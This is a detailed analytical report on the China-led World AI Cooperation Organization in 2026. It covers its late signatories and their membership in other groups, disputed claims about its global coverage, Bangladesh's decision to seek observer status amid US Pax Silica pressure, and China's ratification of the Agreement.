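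The crisis is a weaker explanation for Iran's absence on 16 July than it seems, because Iran needed only one authorized diplomat to sign. It eventually used its ambassador in Beijing, who could presumably have travelled to Shanghai. To explain the absence, the crisis would have had to delay the decision in Tehran. China probably did not keep Iran away to spare Guterres embarrassment either, since Russia, Belarus and Myanmar signed at the ceremony he attended.

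Iran's absence on 16 July is more puzzling than its signature on 31 July. Iran belongs to the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a security and economic grouping led by China and Russia. Eight of that organization's ten members, all but India and Iran, signed the WAICO Agreement on the first day. A declaration by its leaders, reproduced in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*, calls for closer coordination of "development strategies, governance rules, and technical standards" on AI. Xi had described WAICO's purpose in almost the same words in November 2025. The declaration also calls for AI investment projects with voluntary financial support from member states.

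Iran has more to gain from Chinese technology than most signatories, because American sanctions and export controls cut it off from much of the world's advanced hardware and software. WAICO's planned platform for matching countries with AI suppliers could be useful to it. Iran's membership could also make that platform riskier for others, since a company that supplied Iranian buyers through it might face American penalties. The Council would then have to decide how to handle such deals or leave that to the companies.

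Under Article 77 of Iran's constitution, parliament must approve international treaties. The ambassador's signature does not replace that step.

### Brunei, Togo, Sudan, Tanzania and Dominica

The other five countries have little in common apart from their signing date. The signatures of Vietnam and Brunei, a small, oil-rich monarchy, raised the number of signatories in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) from five to seven, out of 11 members. Brunei did not need to sign to benefit from the AI centre that Xi had promised ASEAN.

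Three of Tanzania's neighbours, Kenya, Mozambique and Zambia, were among the original signatories. Common projects in East Africa, such as training officials or building language tools for Swahili, would have been harder to organize without Tanzania. None of the countries bordering Togo had signed. Togo's choice of a minister in charge of both public service efficiency and digital transformation suggests that it was thinking about AI in government offices, though the title alone doesn't prove this.

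Sudan's signature is the hardest of the five to explain, because its government has had more urgent problems than AI policy since civil war broke out in April 2023. But the signature required very little of the government, since its ambassador was already in Beijing, and signing keeps Sudan eligible for whatever WAICO later provides.

Membership is also likely to cost some of these countries little. Sudan, Tanzania and Togo are on the UN's list of least developed countries, so they would probably pay at or near the lowest rate on the Universal Postal Union's scale. They had less reason than Brunei or Vietnam to worry about the cost.

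Dominica has the smallest population of all the signatories. Its interest in WAICO may partly stem from its membership of ALBA, a left-wing regional alliance founded by Cuba and Venezuela, which Dominica joined in 2008. Nicaragua is also a member, and all three countries had signed the WAICO Agreement on 16 July. It is unclear why Dominica signed two weeks after them and one day before the rest of the second group.

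### Why the signatures came at the end of July

All eight countries signed on the last two of the 11 working days between the Shanghai ceremony and the end of the month. Eight governments are unlikely to have chosen the same two days independently. Either a deadline was approaching or somebody, most likely the Chinese foreign ministry, arranged the dates.

The deadline explanation is appealing because a country could plausibly lose the title of "founding member" by waiting. A treaty on lighthouses, buoys and other navigation aids shows how strong the effect can be. The treaty turned IALA, which sets standards for them, into an intergovernmental organization, and states had a year from January 2021 to sign it. According to IALA's *Signing Ceremony of the Convention on the International Organization*, 24 states had signed before the ceremony that marked the end of that period. Another 27 signed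 on the day, and all 51 became "Founding States".

Some details of the WAICO signings are consistent with a similar cut-off. Friday, 31 July was the last working day of the month, a natural date for a signing period to end. Vietnam had a chargé d'affaires sign when it could have waited for an ambassador. Dominica, Georgia and Tanzania apparently signed outside Liu's group meeting, as they might have done if they had to sign before an office closed.

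The evidence against a 31 July deadline is somewhat stronger. Neither Magliveras nor SESEC reports one. The ministry's notice gives no closing date and does not use the words "founding member", which would be odd if the eight had signed just before the deadline. A 15-day signing period would also be much shorter than IALA's, which lasted a year, and would go against China's interest in having as many founders as possible.

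China's foreign ministry now counts 38 founding members, one more than the 37 countries that SESEC listed in early August. If the extra country signed in August, founding status was still available after 31 July, but the country may have signed earlier without appearing in the notice or in SESEC's list. A deadline later in the year is still possible, but it would not explain a rush in July.

A simpler explanation is that the foreign ministry gathered the countries whose papers were ready and offered them a date. Liu's meeting with five delegations looks like such a gathering. The two visiting ministers may have set the date, with the embassies fitting in around them. Two weeks is a reasonable time for a government to finish approving a treaty it already knew about. The text is nine pages by DENIC's count and would not have taken long to read, although legal checks and a cabinet's agenda can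 delay even a short document.

Some governments may also have waited to see who signed first. Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa were among the first signatories, and Guterres had attended the ceremony, so a country signing at the end of July ran less risk of joining an organization with few other members. This could explain why a country signed late, but not why eight signed within two days.

The available evidence does not establish why the eight signatures came on 30 and 31 July. An arrangement by the host is a more likely explanation than a formal cut-off on 31 July. China may also have pressed informally for signatures by the end of the month, which would have had much the same effect as a deadline. The Agreement's signature clause could confirm or rule out a formal deadline, but only correspondence between the governments would reveal an informal one.

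### The same terms as the first 29

The eight countries appear to have joined on the same terms as the original signatories. They signed the same Agreement and have the same title of founding member. The ministry's notice mentions no separate protocol, special condition or reservation for any of them.

The asterisk beside the eight in SESEC's list of members means only that they signed after the ceremony. Like the first 29 signatories, they were entitled to ratify but not yet bound.

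The eight later signatories lost no influence by signing two weeks late, because the Council did not exist yet. They mainly missed the publicity, including the group photograph with Guterres. After signing, Dominica or Vietnam could overtake any of the original signatories by ratifying first.

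## Who had joined by August 2026 and who had not

Thirty-seven countries are on record as having signed the Agreement by August 2026, but China's foreign ministry counts 38 founding members. The identity of the 38th is unclear.

### 37 names and a count of 38

SESEC published its list of 37 countries on 7 August. On 19 August, Stanciuc (2026) gave the total as 38 in *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*, relying on the South China Morning Post. Xinhua reported that Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun used the same number on 9 November. Neither Stanciuc nor Guo named the countries.

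Most likely, one more country signed after the group at the end of July and no later than 19 August, when Stanciuc's article appeared. Or SESEC may have missed a country that signed earlier. Another possibility is that somebody counted Bangladesh, which announced on 1 August that it would join as an observer. That might explain a newspaper's total but not the ministry's, because Guo spoke of founding members.

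Press totals are a poor guide to when countries joined. The Daily Observer's *BD to join China-led WAICO as observer* (2026), printed in Dhaka on 2 August, still gave the number of founders as 29, although all eight later countries had signed by then.

The comparisons below use the 37 known names, so any list of absentees could be wrong by one country.

### The signatories by region

The table follows SESEC's regional grouping, which puts Russia in Asia and Georgia in Europe. The figures in brackets are UN population estimates for mid-2025, in millions.

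| Region | Signatories | Population (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Asia (16) | China (1,416.1), Indonesia (285.7), Pakistan (255.2), Russia (144.0), Vietnam (101.6), Iran (92.4), Myanmar (54.9), Uzbekistan (37.1), Malaysia (36.0), Kazakhstan (20.8), Cambodia (17.8), Tajikistan (10.8), Laos (7.9), Kyrgyzstan (7.3), Oman (5.5), Brunei (0.5) | 2,493.6 |
| Africa (13) | Ethiopia (135.5), Tanzania (70.5), South Africa (64.7), Kenya (57.5), Sudan (51.7), Algeria (47.4), Mozambique (35.6), Cameroon (29.9), Zambia (21.9), Senegal (18.9), Togo (9.7), Congo (Brazzaville) (6.5), Lesotho (2.4) | 552.2 |
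| Latin America and the Caribbean (5) | Brazil (212.8), Venezuela (28.5), Cuba (10.9), Nicaragua (7.0), Dominica (0.1) | 259.3 |
| Europe (3) | Belarus (9.0), Serbia (6.7), Georgia (3.8) | 19.5 |
| Total (37) | | 3,324.6 |

Signatories are spread very unevenly within these regions. All the Central Asian republics except Turkmenistan signed, but China is the only signatory in East Asia, Pakistan the only one in South Asia, and Oman the only one among the six Gulf monarchies. Three of Africa's four most populous countries (Nigeria, Egypt and the Democratic Republic of the Congo) did not sign, and neither did Mexico, Colombia or Argentina. No Pacific island state signed.

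None of the 37 belongs to the European Union or the OECD, though Brazil and Indonesia are candidates for OECD membership and Serbia is a candidate for the EU.

### Overlap with other groups

BRICS is a group of large emerging economies. The table below leaves out BRICS partner countries and Saudi Arabia, which received an invitation to join in 2023 but whose status has been ambiguous since. For the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), the table uses the 28 countries and the EU that were members before the partnership merged with the OECD's own AI work in 2024. The merger brought in the remaining OECD members, none of which has signed the WAICO Agreement.

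| Group | Signed the Agreement | Not among the 37 |
|---|---|---|
| BRICS | Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran, Russia, South Africa | Egypt, India, United Arab Emirates |
| ASEAN | Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Vietnam | Philippines, Singapore, Thailand, Timor-Leste |
| Shanghai Cooperation Organization | Belarus, China, Iran, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | India |
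| GPAI | Brazil, Senegal, Serbia | The EU and 12 of its member states (Belgium, Czech Republic, Denmark, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovenia, Spain, Sweden); United States, Canada, Mexico, Argentina; United Kingdom, Turkey, Israel; India, Japan, South Korea, Singapore; Australia, New Zealand |

The closest match is with the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, all of whose members except India have signed. But WAICO also includes many countries outside China's existing groups. Eighteen of the 37 signatories belong to none of BRICS, ASEAN or the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, and 11 of those 18 are African.

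Few GPAI members signed. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia did, evidently thinking they could belong to both bodies, so a signature does not necessarily mean a country rejects GPAI. India, which belongs to BRICS, the Shanghai Cooperation Organization and GPAI, did not sign, unlike most of its partners.

### What absent governments have said

The only record of India's position dates from before Prime Minister Narendra Modi travelled to China for the Shanghai Cooperation Organization's summit in August 2025. Officials said then that they were open to more dialogue and could accept a sentence welcoming WAICO in the leaders' declaration, without committing India to join, according to Outlook Business' *India Signals Cautious Backing for China's Global AI Body*, which relays an Economic Times report. One said India had always favoured cooperation that "manages risks as well as promotes innovation".

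That states a position without giving a reason, and it dates from almost a year before the Agreement opened for signature, so it can't be a judgment of its terms. Not all Indian commentators have been happy with the outcome. The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026), an opinion piece, complains of India's "self-imposed absence" from alliances on AI. This seems overstated, because India belongs to GPAI and, according to Eco-Business' *China-led AI bloc could narrow digital divide, expand global influence*, to Pax Silica, the American initiative to secure supply chains for AI models, chips and critical minerals.

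Thailand was friendly but did not join. According to a Thai Ministry of Foreign Affairs notice about the opening ceremony (2026), Prime Minister Anutin praised China's leadership in AI at the Shanghai conference and promised to work closely with it, particularly against cross-border crime and online scams. The ministry described the conference as a platform for putting WAICO into practice but gave no reason for not signing.

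Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the EU's 27 member states are not on the list, but their absence alone does not show why. A government may have decided against joining, its lawyers may still be reading the text, or its cabinet may never have considered the question. Magliveras and Ludovika both attributed the EU's absence to its own approach to regulation, but these are scholars' explanations, not statements by the governments concerned.

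American pressure is an obvious possible reason for not joining, particularly for Singapore, India and the Philippines, which Eco-Business lists as members of Pax Silica. In mid-August Reuters reported on a draft letter from the US State Department to 35 governments that had signed an American "AI Opportunity Statement" in June. According to the Reuters dispatch in The Jerusalem Post, the drafters wrote that commitment to Pax Silica "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives". They did not mention China, but a US official told Reuters that the message was "you can't have it both ways". China's embassy in Washington replied that politicizing technology would stifle progress in AI.

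The letter cannot be why some countries stayed away in July, because it was still an unsent draft a month later. American diplomats may have made the same point earlier in private.

The letter would also threaten very few of the existing signatories. Kazakhstan, which joined Pax Silica in June and signed the WAICO Agreement in July, was the only country known to be in both. As The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* points out, the full list of 35 addressees had not surfaced, so there may be other cases. From what is known, the letter would do more to discourage new members than to remove existing ones. Kazakhstan is also hard to threaten because the United States wants its minerals.

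### Do the signatories cover nearly half the world?

The China Centre for International Science and Technology Exchange estimates that the 37 countries account for nearly half of the world's population and territory, according to SESEC. Both shares are smaller based on UN figures.

The population total in the table above is 2,493.6 + 552.2 + 259.3 + 19.5 = 3,324.6 million. The signatories therefore have 40.4% of the world's population, which the UN estimates at 8,231.6 million for mid-2025.

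For territory, the sum below uses surface area in UN statistics, which includes lakes and rivers but leaves out Antarctica:

- Russia (17.1 million square kilometres), China (9.6), Brazil (8.5), Kazakhstan (2.7) and Algeria (2.4) come to 40.3 million.
- Indonesia (1.9), Sudan (1.9), Iran (1.6), South Africa (1.2) and Ethiopia (1.1) add 7.7 million.
- The other 27 countries add 9.4 million.

The total is 57.4 million square kilometres out of about 136 million, or 42%. UN tables vary slightly in how they treat disputed areas and inland water, but this would change the result by about one percentage point, not eight.

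Counting the unnamed 38th country does not make the estimate correct. WAICO would need another 790 million people to reach half of the world's population, and India is the only absent country with that many. It would need another 10.7 million square kilometres to reach half of the world's territory, which is more than Canada or the United States has. "About two fifths" would have been accurate.

A few countries account for most of the signatories' combined population and land area. China has 43% of the signatories' population, and the other 36 together have 23% of the world's population. Russia, China and Brazil together have 61% of the signatories' land.

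### A voice for developing countries or a channel for Chinese technology

Supporters and critics of WAICO broadly agree that most of the signatories have little AI capacity of their own. China's core AI industries were worth more than 1.2 trillion yuan (about $175 billion) in 2025, according to Xinhua, and no other signatory has an AI industry near that size. Supporters see this gap as the reason to have the organization, while critics expect it to let China set the terms.

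The supporters' best evidence is the membership. Thirty-four of the 37 signatories were not in GPAI, and WAICO offers each of them a vote. President Tokayev of Kazakhstan told the Shanghai conference that WAICO could become a leading international institution shaping the future of AI. *China's vision for global AI governance*, from CISS, a security-studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that AI governance should deliver public goods and not be used to contain a rival's technology.

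Some of the people who would do the work were also pleased. CGTN's *Does AI Governance Need a "Circle of Friends"?* (2026) includes remarks by Joseph Muliaro Wafula, who heads an African centre for AI training at a Kenyan university. His university and Fudan University already belong to a UN-supported network on AI capacity building, and he expected WAICO to speed up work begun there. Danil Kerimi, who sits on an oversight committee at WIPO, liked that Xi had promised a specific number of training places, because China would have to provide them.

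This praise deserves somewhat less weight because a Fudan University centre that had hosted the speakers selected the remarks from Chinese state television. The most informative remark came from Golestan Sally Radwan, chief digital officer of the UN Environment Programme. She welcomed the cooperation but said her agency was still hoping for an invitation, since WAICO was so far "mainly between countries".

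WAICO's members already had a seat in the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where every country can take part, so it is hard to argue that WAICO gives a voice to countries without one. It also cannot speak for developing countries in general while so many of them are outside it. Seven large countries that have not joined (India, Nigeria, Bangladesh, Mexico, Egypt, the Philippines and the Democratic Republic of the Congo) have about 2.36 billion people between them, compared with 1.91 billion in all the signatories other than China. Supporters can fairly answer the first point by saying that a vote in an organization with its own budget is worth more than a speaking slot at a UN meeting. Their answer to the second, that the absent countries are free to apply, is weaker.

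*China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) sets out the critics' case most fully. It is a set of short comments collected by CEIAS, a Slovak think tank that studies Asia. In it, Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a group that campaigns for free expression, argues that WAICO can matter without replacing existing bodies. In his view, if it trains officials, convenes governments and sets technical standards, people will gradually come to regard its methods as best practice. Member governments can then promote those methods in more influential forums.

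Caster worries mainly about human rights. He thinks that China's version of multilateralism defers to state control of information, and he cites a position paper on "digital sovereignty" that China presented at the UN in July 2026. In that paper, as Stanciuc quotes it, China says that all countries "have the right to independently choose their paths" in developing digital technology, which on its face is the opposite of imposing a model on them. Caster replies that a government's freedom to choose may include the freedom to censor and monitor its own citizens. His objection is serious, but it would apply to much of what governments do with AI inside or outside WAICO, and the organization had not yet trained an official or adopted a standard that anyone could examine.

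He is less convincing on Serbia, whose signature he calls a wake-up call for Europe. Serbia also belongs to GPAI, so it seems more likely to be joining whatever is open to it than changing sides.

Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at CEIAS, thinks it may be a mistake to read WAICO mainly as a rule-making body. On present evidence, she sees it mostly as a framework for what China was already doing with individual countries. If Chinese standards spread, she expects them to do so more through infrastructure and models than through documents. For example, a health ministry might build its patient-record system on a Chinese model because the model is cheap and has a permissive licence. Its staff would learn the model's tools, the next system would have to work with the first, and the ministry would end up following Chinese technical practice without anyone having voted for it.

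Shinan Hao, who teaches international relations at Shanghai International Studies University, makes much the same prediction as Western critics but is less troubled by it. Hao told Eco-Business that developing countries' ties with China would probably deepen as they adopted its models, infrastructure and standards, much as they had under the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building ports, railways and power plants abroad. WAICO could turn scattered commercial projects into a steadier network by adding training and finance.

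Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University, rejects the suspicion behind such arguments. He told the same outlet that China's concern about the digital divide was sincere, that its training could do real good, and that the idea of using technical assistance to impose values was "a far-fetched fantasy". He may well be right about China's motives, but Hao and Blablová's claim is about effects, and a country can become dependent on a supplier that meant well.

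A better reply is that the models are open-weight, so anyone can download, run and modify them, as Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, explains in her contribution to the CEIAS collection. Her main point is that no one can charge much for such a model. Openness also limits political leverage, because China cannot take back a model that a ministry has already downloaded. It can still withhold the next version, and Reuters has reported that China is considering restrictions on foreign access to some of its leading models.

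Countries do not need to join WAICO to use open Chinese models. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, the main public library of open models, according to figures from its chief executive that The Next Web cites. A country that stays out of WAICO may therefore end up using as much Chinese AI as one that joins, and membership itself could have a fairly small effect.

The critics are probably right that Chinese technology will spread among the signatories and bring technical practices with it. There is much less support so far for the idea that this will happen through WAICO's Council, because China has one vote there and the Agreement's wording on standards is weak. The platform for matching countries with suppliers would be a more natural channel. Much depends on whether it lists Korean, Indian or American products alongside Chinese ones, or only products from member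 states, in which case China would face very little competition.

Chinese influence could be useful to everybody in the area of safety. Blablová notes that studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to "jailbreak" (trick into ignoring their safety rules) than comparable Western ones. Poor countries that adopt those models will inherit the weakness, and few can test for it alone. If WAICO pushed Chinese developers towards stricter testing, both its members and people in countries that never signed would benefit.

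## Bangladesh's choice of observer status, August 2026

On 1 August 2026, the day after seven countries signed the Agreement, Bangladesh's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced that the country would join WAICO, "initially as an observer". Bangladesh has about 175 million people. As a full member, it would have the fifth-largest population in the organization, ahead of Russia, and would be the second member from South Asia, after Pakistan.

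### The weeks before the announcement

Tarique Rahman became prime minister in February 2026 and chose China for his first trip abroad, from 22 to 26 June. *Recalibrating Foreign Policy*, published by ISAS, a South Asian studies institute in Singapore, lists 15 memorandums of understanding and two agreements from the visit, and a Chinese pledge of about $300 million. Commentators then argued over whether Bangladesh was turning towards Beijing or trying to stay on good terms with several powers at once.

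Fakir Mahbub Anam, Bangladesh's minister for telecommunications and information technology, spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 18 July, two days after the signing ceremony. He said that Bangladesh was working on rules for AI based on human rights, ethics and inclusive development, and was reforming its digital laws, according to The Daily Observer's *Works on human-centric nat'l AI Policy ongoing* (2026). Bangladesh therefore knew about WAICO and could easily have sent somebody to sign, but it had probably not made up its mind.

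Sergio Gor, Donald Trump's special envoy for South and Central Asia, visited Dhaka from 30 July to 1 August. On the first day he met the foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, a couple of hours after the Chinese ambassador did, according to The Wire's *As Dhaka Deepens China Relations, US Mounts Strategic Push in Bangladesh*.

After the talks, reporters asked Khalilur about American unease over Bangladesh's use of Chinese technology, and whether Chinese AI had come up. He answered that "two rival systems are taking shape, and the world is splintering into two blocs", The Daily Observer reported. He mentioned WAICO in the same exchange. He did not say which bloc Bangladesh preferred or what Gor had told him.

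Gor met the prime minister on 1 August and raised Pax Silica, the American supply-chain initiative. Accounts differ on how firm his offer was. The Wire reported that he urged Bangladesh to join. The Pioneer's *Gor calls on Bangladesh PM to join Pax Silica initiative* (2026) has a similar headline, but the article itself is milder, reporting that Gor said Bangladesh had significant potential to become a partner. Its details come from the Bangladeshi foreign ministry by way of a Dhaka newspaper. Manab Zamin, another Dhaka daily, reported in *চীনা এআই সংস্থার পর্যবেক্ষক হওয়ার সিদ্ধান্ত বাংলাদেশের* (2026) that Gor said Bangladesh might get the opportunity in future.

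If the milder accounts are right, Bangladesh had no firm invitation to accept or refuse that day, so it did not choose WAICO over Pax Silica.

The foreign ministry posted its announcement on Facebook around midday, according to Manab Zamin. The Wire puts it "hours" after Gor's meeting with the prime minister. The decision was probably made before the meeting, because a government rarely decides to enter an international organization in a few hours, and the foreign minister had been talking about WAICO two days earlier. The ministry may still have timed the announcement deliberately, but a snub to Gor would have been odd on a day when the prime minister was asking for American investment in information technology.

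### What the ministry said

The ministry attributed four aims to WAICO: cooperation on innovation, a narrower digital divide, an open and non-discriminatory environment for AI, and regulations that keep the technology safe and beneficial. The first three are fairly close to the purposes in the Agreement, but the fourth goes further than the Agreement's purpose of addressing the risks of AI collectively. Bangladeshis who read the statement could reasonably expect WAICO to have a larger regulatory role than its founding treaty gives it.

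The statement was much less informative about Bangladesh's own motives. *Bangladesh joins global AI body as WAICO observer* (2026), from the state news agency BSS, comes closest to giving a motive. It reported that the government had decided to engage with WAICO, "which was established on July 16, 2026, to strengthen international cooperation" on AI, but the phrase about cooperation may describe WAICO's purpose rather than Bangladesh's reason for taking part.

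Neither BSS nor *Bangladesh decides to join Shanghai-based WAICO as observer*, from the private news agency UNB, reports why Bangladesh chose observer status instead of membership. The only clue is the word "initially", which appears in both and implies that the government saw observer status as a first stage and wanted people to know it. The word does not commit Bangladesh to a second stage, and the ministry gave no date or condition for one.

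Bangladesh has moved from observer to full member in another organization before. It became an observer in 2010 at CICA, a forum of Asian states on security and confidence-building, and CICA's members unanimously agreed to make it a full member four years later, according to The Daily Star's *Bangladesh to become CICA member today* (2014). That decision also came just before a summit in Shanghai. This is a single precedent, but it makes it more plausible that Bangladesh will be an observer only "initially".

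### An observer without a Council

On 1 August, Bangladesh could decide to seek observer status in WAICO, but nobody yet had the power to grant it. The Council admits observers, and it did not exist yet. No country had ratified the Agreement, which needs three ratifications to enter into force.

Most of the news coverage blurred the difference between deciding to join and having joined. UNB wrote that Bangladesh had "decided to join", which is accurate, but BSS's headline described Bangladesh as joining. By 12 September, *Pax Silica offers opportunity but raises questions for Bangladesh* (2026), a summary by the Indian news agency IANS of an analysis in the magazine The Diplomat, referred to the country's "observer status" as though Bangladesh already had it. None of the three mentions an application or an approval.

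Bangladesh cannot have formally become an observer before November, when China became the first country to ratify. Two more countries would then have to ratify, and the Council would have to meet and vote. Full membership would require a further decision by Bangladesh, and IANS reported no move towards one in September.

Until then, the announcement is best understood as a public statement of intent. Bangladesh may also have sent China a formal request for the Council to consider at its first meeting, or it may have an informal understanding that it can attend preparatory meetings. New organizations often need such meetings. A commission of signatories ran the International Renewable Energy Agency from its founding conference in January 2009 until its Assembly first met in April 2011. If WAICO's signatories are doing something similar, they could let Bangladeshi officials sit in without waiting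 for the treaty's formal procedures, but this would be a courtesy they could withdraw.

It is worth comparing this with what Bangladesh would have got by signing, as Vietnam and Tanzania did the day before:

| | Signing in July | Announcing observer status |
|---|---|---|
| Whose agreement is needed | Nobody else's, while the Agreement is open for signature | The Council's, once it exists |
| Duties straight away | Not to defeat the treaty's purpose | None |
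| Annual contributions | None before ratification | None reported |
| Title | Founding member | None until the Council decides |
| Way to full membership | Ratify, probably without the Council's approval | Sign, if that is still possible, or accede with the Council's approval |

Legally, signing looks like the better choice. It would have placed almost no obligations on Bangladesh and left it free to ratify later or not at all. A government that only wanted to keep its options open could have signed and then waited, as many of the signatories may well do.

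The best explanation for Bangladesh's decision not to sign is political. Newspapers call a signatory a founding member of a Chinese-led organization whether or not its parliament ever votes on the treaty, and few people in Washington or Delhi would check whether it had ratified. "Observer" sounds more cautious, even though signing would have added only the duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose.

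### Guesses about the motive

Most of the commentary is about Bangladesh's position between the United States and China, and little of it is about WAICO itself. Manab Zamin's diplomatic correspondent saw parallel American and Chinese interest in the country and thought that the events of 1 August had added a new dimension to its technology diplomacy, but did not argue that the decision was right or wrong.

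Indian analysts paid more attention to China's gains. The Centre for Peace Studies' *Daily Bangladesh Watch* (2026), a bulletin from a New Delhi think tank, took the decision as a sign of China's growing digital and technological footprint. That may be true of the agreements since June as a whole, but it seems too strong a reading of this one decision, since an observer has no reported obligation to buy, adopt or even attend anything.

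The analysis that IANS summarized is more useful because it covers what Bangladesh could do with a partnership. Pax Silica might help Bangladesh diversify an economy that depends heavily on garment exports. But the country exports only $8 million of semiconductors a year, and reaching its 2030 target of $1 billion would require 125-fold growth in about four years. Its power supply is unreliable and its research capacity is weak. According to the analysis, Bangladesh is far from being able to bargain as an equal.

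The analysis also describes risks on each side. China is Bangladesh's largest source of imports and a major investor in its infrastructure, so joining an American group could hurt Bangladesh. Closer ties with the United States could bring expectations about technical standards, supply chains and vendors. On this view, either bloc could limit Bangladesh's choices, which is a decent argument for entering WAICO at the lowest level available. The government itself has not made this argument.

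Two more ordinary explanations fit what ministers have said. Bangladesh was still writing its own AI policy in July, which gave it some reason to watch others negotiate before taking a position. The government also has a "Bangladesh First" principle of assessing the benefits of any multilateral body before deciding whether to join, which the state minister for foreign affairs, Shama Obayed Islam, described on 1 September, according to The Daily Observer's *Bangladesh to review Mecca pact before joining* (2026). She was answering a question about a different agreement, but the same principle would favor observing WAICO first, since the cost of membership and the projects it would bring were not yet known in August.

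### How far American pressure mattered

The only account of an American reaction to the decision is second-hand. A senior official in Bangladesh's foreign ministry told The Wire anonymously that the decision had raised concerns in Washington because of China's expanding role in communications systems, undersea cables, AI, 5G and military technology. The official said the United States would prefer Bangladesh to work with American, Western or allied partners in those areas. The official was well placed to know, but had an interest in how the story was reported, and might have been repeating a general American complaint about China more than a specific one about WAICO.

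In public, American officials continued to court Bangladesh. After meeting the prime minister, Gor posted on X that economic cooperation with Bangladesh was a US priority. The prime minister's office said that about 45 executives from 25 American companies would soon visit. Within days, the commander of the US Pacific Fleet, Admiral Steve Koehler, was in Dhaka to discuss an agreement on sharing military secrets, which the United States has wanted for years.

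The United States also had larger worries than Bangladesh's observer status. Bangladesh was preparing to buy 20 Chinese J-10CE fighter aircraft for about $2.2 billion, according to media reports cited by The Wire.

The proposed military agreement would manage the same rivalry more narrowly. According to the foreign ministry official, Bangladesh could still buy arms from anyone but could not let a Chinese contractor repair sensitive American equipment. That restriction would apply only to particular machines, whereas American policy on AI was moving towards restricting membership itself.

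That shift came mostly after Bangladesh's decision. In January 2026 Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who designed Pax Silica, said he was not interested in a "purity test" and that anyone who applied one "would quickly run out of friends". *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* (Wong, Babic and Ilovski, 2026) contrasts this with the draft letter to partners that Reuters reported in August, with the line "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". The State Department would not discuss the draft when Reuters asked about it.

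By late October the department was saying much the same on the record. In a statement quoted in AsiaOne's *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026), it said a country could not be a trusted partner in Pax Silica while "substantively engaging" in initiatives with a competing vision.

None of this can explain Bangladesh's choice on 1 August, when Helberg's softer position was still the latest public one. American officials may have applied pressure privately, and the questions to Khalilur on 30 July show that American unease was already well known in Dhaka. If Gor was trying to keep Bangladesh out of WAICO altogether, he failed. If he was only trying to keep it from signing, he may have succeeded, though Bangladesh may never have intended to sign.

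The October wording could make observer status more valuable than it looked in August. "Substantively" presumably means that some engagement doesn't count, and attending meetings without a vote may well be an example. Bangladesh could then argue that it remains eligible for Pax Silica, which would be harder for a founding member to argue. The State Department has not said what counts as substantive engagement.

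Kazakhstan is a reason not to overstate the importance of this, since AsiaOne still described it as a member of both groups in late October. Kazakhstan had also signed an investment deal worth up to $10 billion for a cluster of data centres, involving the American chipmaker Nvidia. "Everyone is hedging," said Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat now at Harvard, though she called her country's position "very precarious". Kazakhstan can bargain with its minerals and cheap electricity. Bangladesh has less to offer, which may be why it was more careful.

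### Singapore and other possible entrants

AsiaOne reports that Singapore says it is considering joining WAICO, but does not specify whether as a member or an observer. Singapore's joining would matter more to the United States than Bangladesh's decision, because Singapore already belongs to Pax Silica and is one of Asia's main centres for data and finance. Singapore also has more to lose than Bangladesh, because American AI companies are investing there and Anthropic is setting up an office.

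Wong and colleagues give one reason why a country this close to the United States might want a second option. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to restrict its two most advanced models to American nationals. The department later lifted the order, but the order had shown that foreign customers could lose access suddenly. This is a strong argument for having Chinese models available, though not necessarily for joining WAICO.

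China wants its other neighbours in Southeast Asia to join too. Nanyang Technological University's *China and US push Southeast Asia over their AI blocs* (2026) quotes Dylan Loh, a foreign-policy scholar at the Singapore university, as saying that pressure from both powers was nothing new but that they were now "much more prepared" to apply it publicly. Indonesia, which has signed the Agreement, is resisting a choice between the two blocs. Mari Pangestu, vice-chair of its National Economic Council, said that it should be able to take part in both and choose the better system.

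Among international organizations, the UN Environment Programme would be an obvious candidate for observer status. It was hoping for an invitation after the Shanghai conference.

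## From signature to binding membership, August to December 2026

Signing slowed almost to a stop after July. The last signatures with a known date are from 31 July. One more country had apparently signed by 19 August, and no later signature is known. On 6 November 2026 the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which acts for China's legislature between its annual sessions, approved ratification of the Agreement. In early December there was still no public sign that another government had done the same. Although WAICO had 38 founding members, almost certainly none of them was yet a member in the legal sense.

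### China's ratification

The legislature's approval is only part of ratification. Under China's constitution, the Standing Committee decides whether to ratify a treaty, and the president then ratifies it in line with that decision. The foreign ministry delivers the signed instrument to the depositary. China would normally count towards the three ratifications that bring the Agreement into force only after that delivery.

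The decision that Beijing Daily posted on the evening of 6 November covers only the legislature's approval. Three days later, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun told reporters that China had taken the lead in ratifying, but Xinhua did not report him mentioning a deposit of the instrument of ratification. The deposit is probably a formality. If the Chinese government is the depositary, which would be natural for the host, the instrument may only have to move between offices in the foreign ministry.

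Guo called the ratification proof of China's sincerity. Guangming Daily, a Communist Party newspaper, praised China in a commentary on 15 November for taking the fastest possible action, in less than four months.

China had moved faster in 2025, when it founded the International Organization for Mediation, a Hong Kong-based intergovernmental body that helps settle disputes between states, and between investors and states. Governments signed its convention on 30 May 2025, and the Standing Committee approved ratification 28 days later, on 27 June. The WAICO Agreement took 113 days. The committee normally meets about every two months, so it had probably held at least one session since July without dealing with WAICO. The government has not explained the wait. It may have had legal work to finish, such as deciding what immunities WAICO's staff would have in Shanghai, or it may have seen no reason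 to hurry while no other signatory was close to ratifying.

### Four months of getting ready

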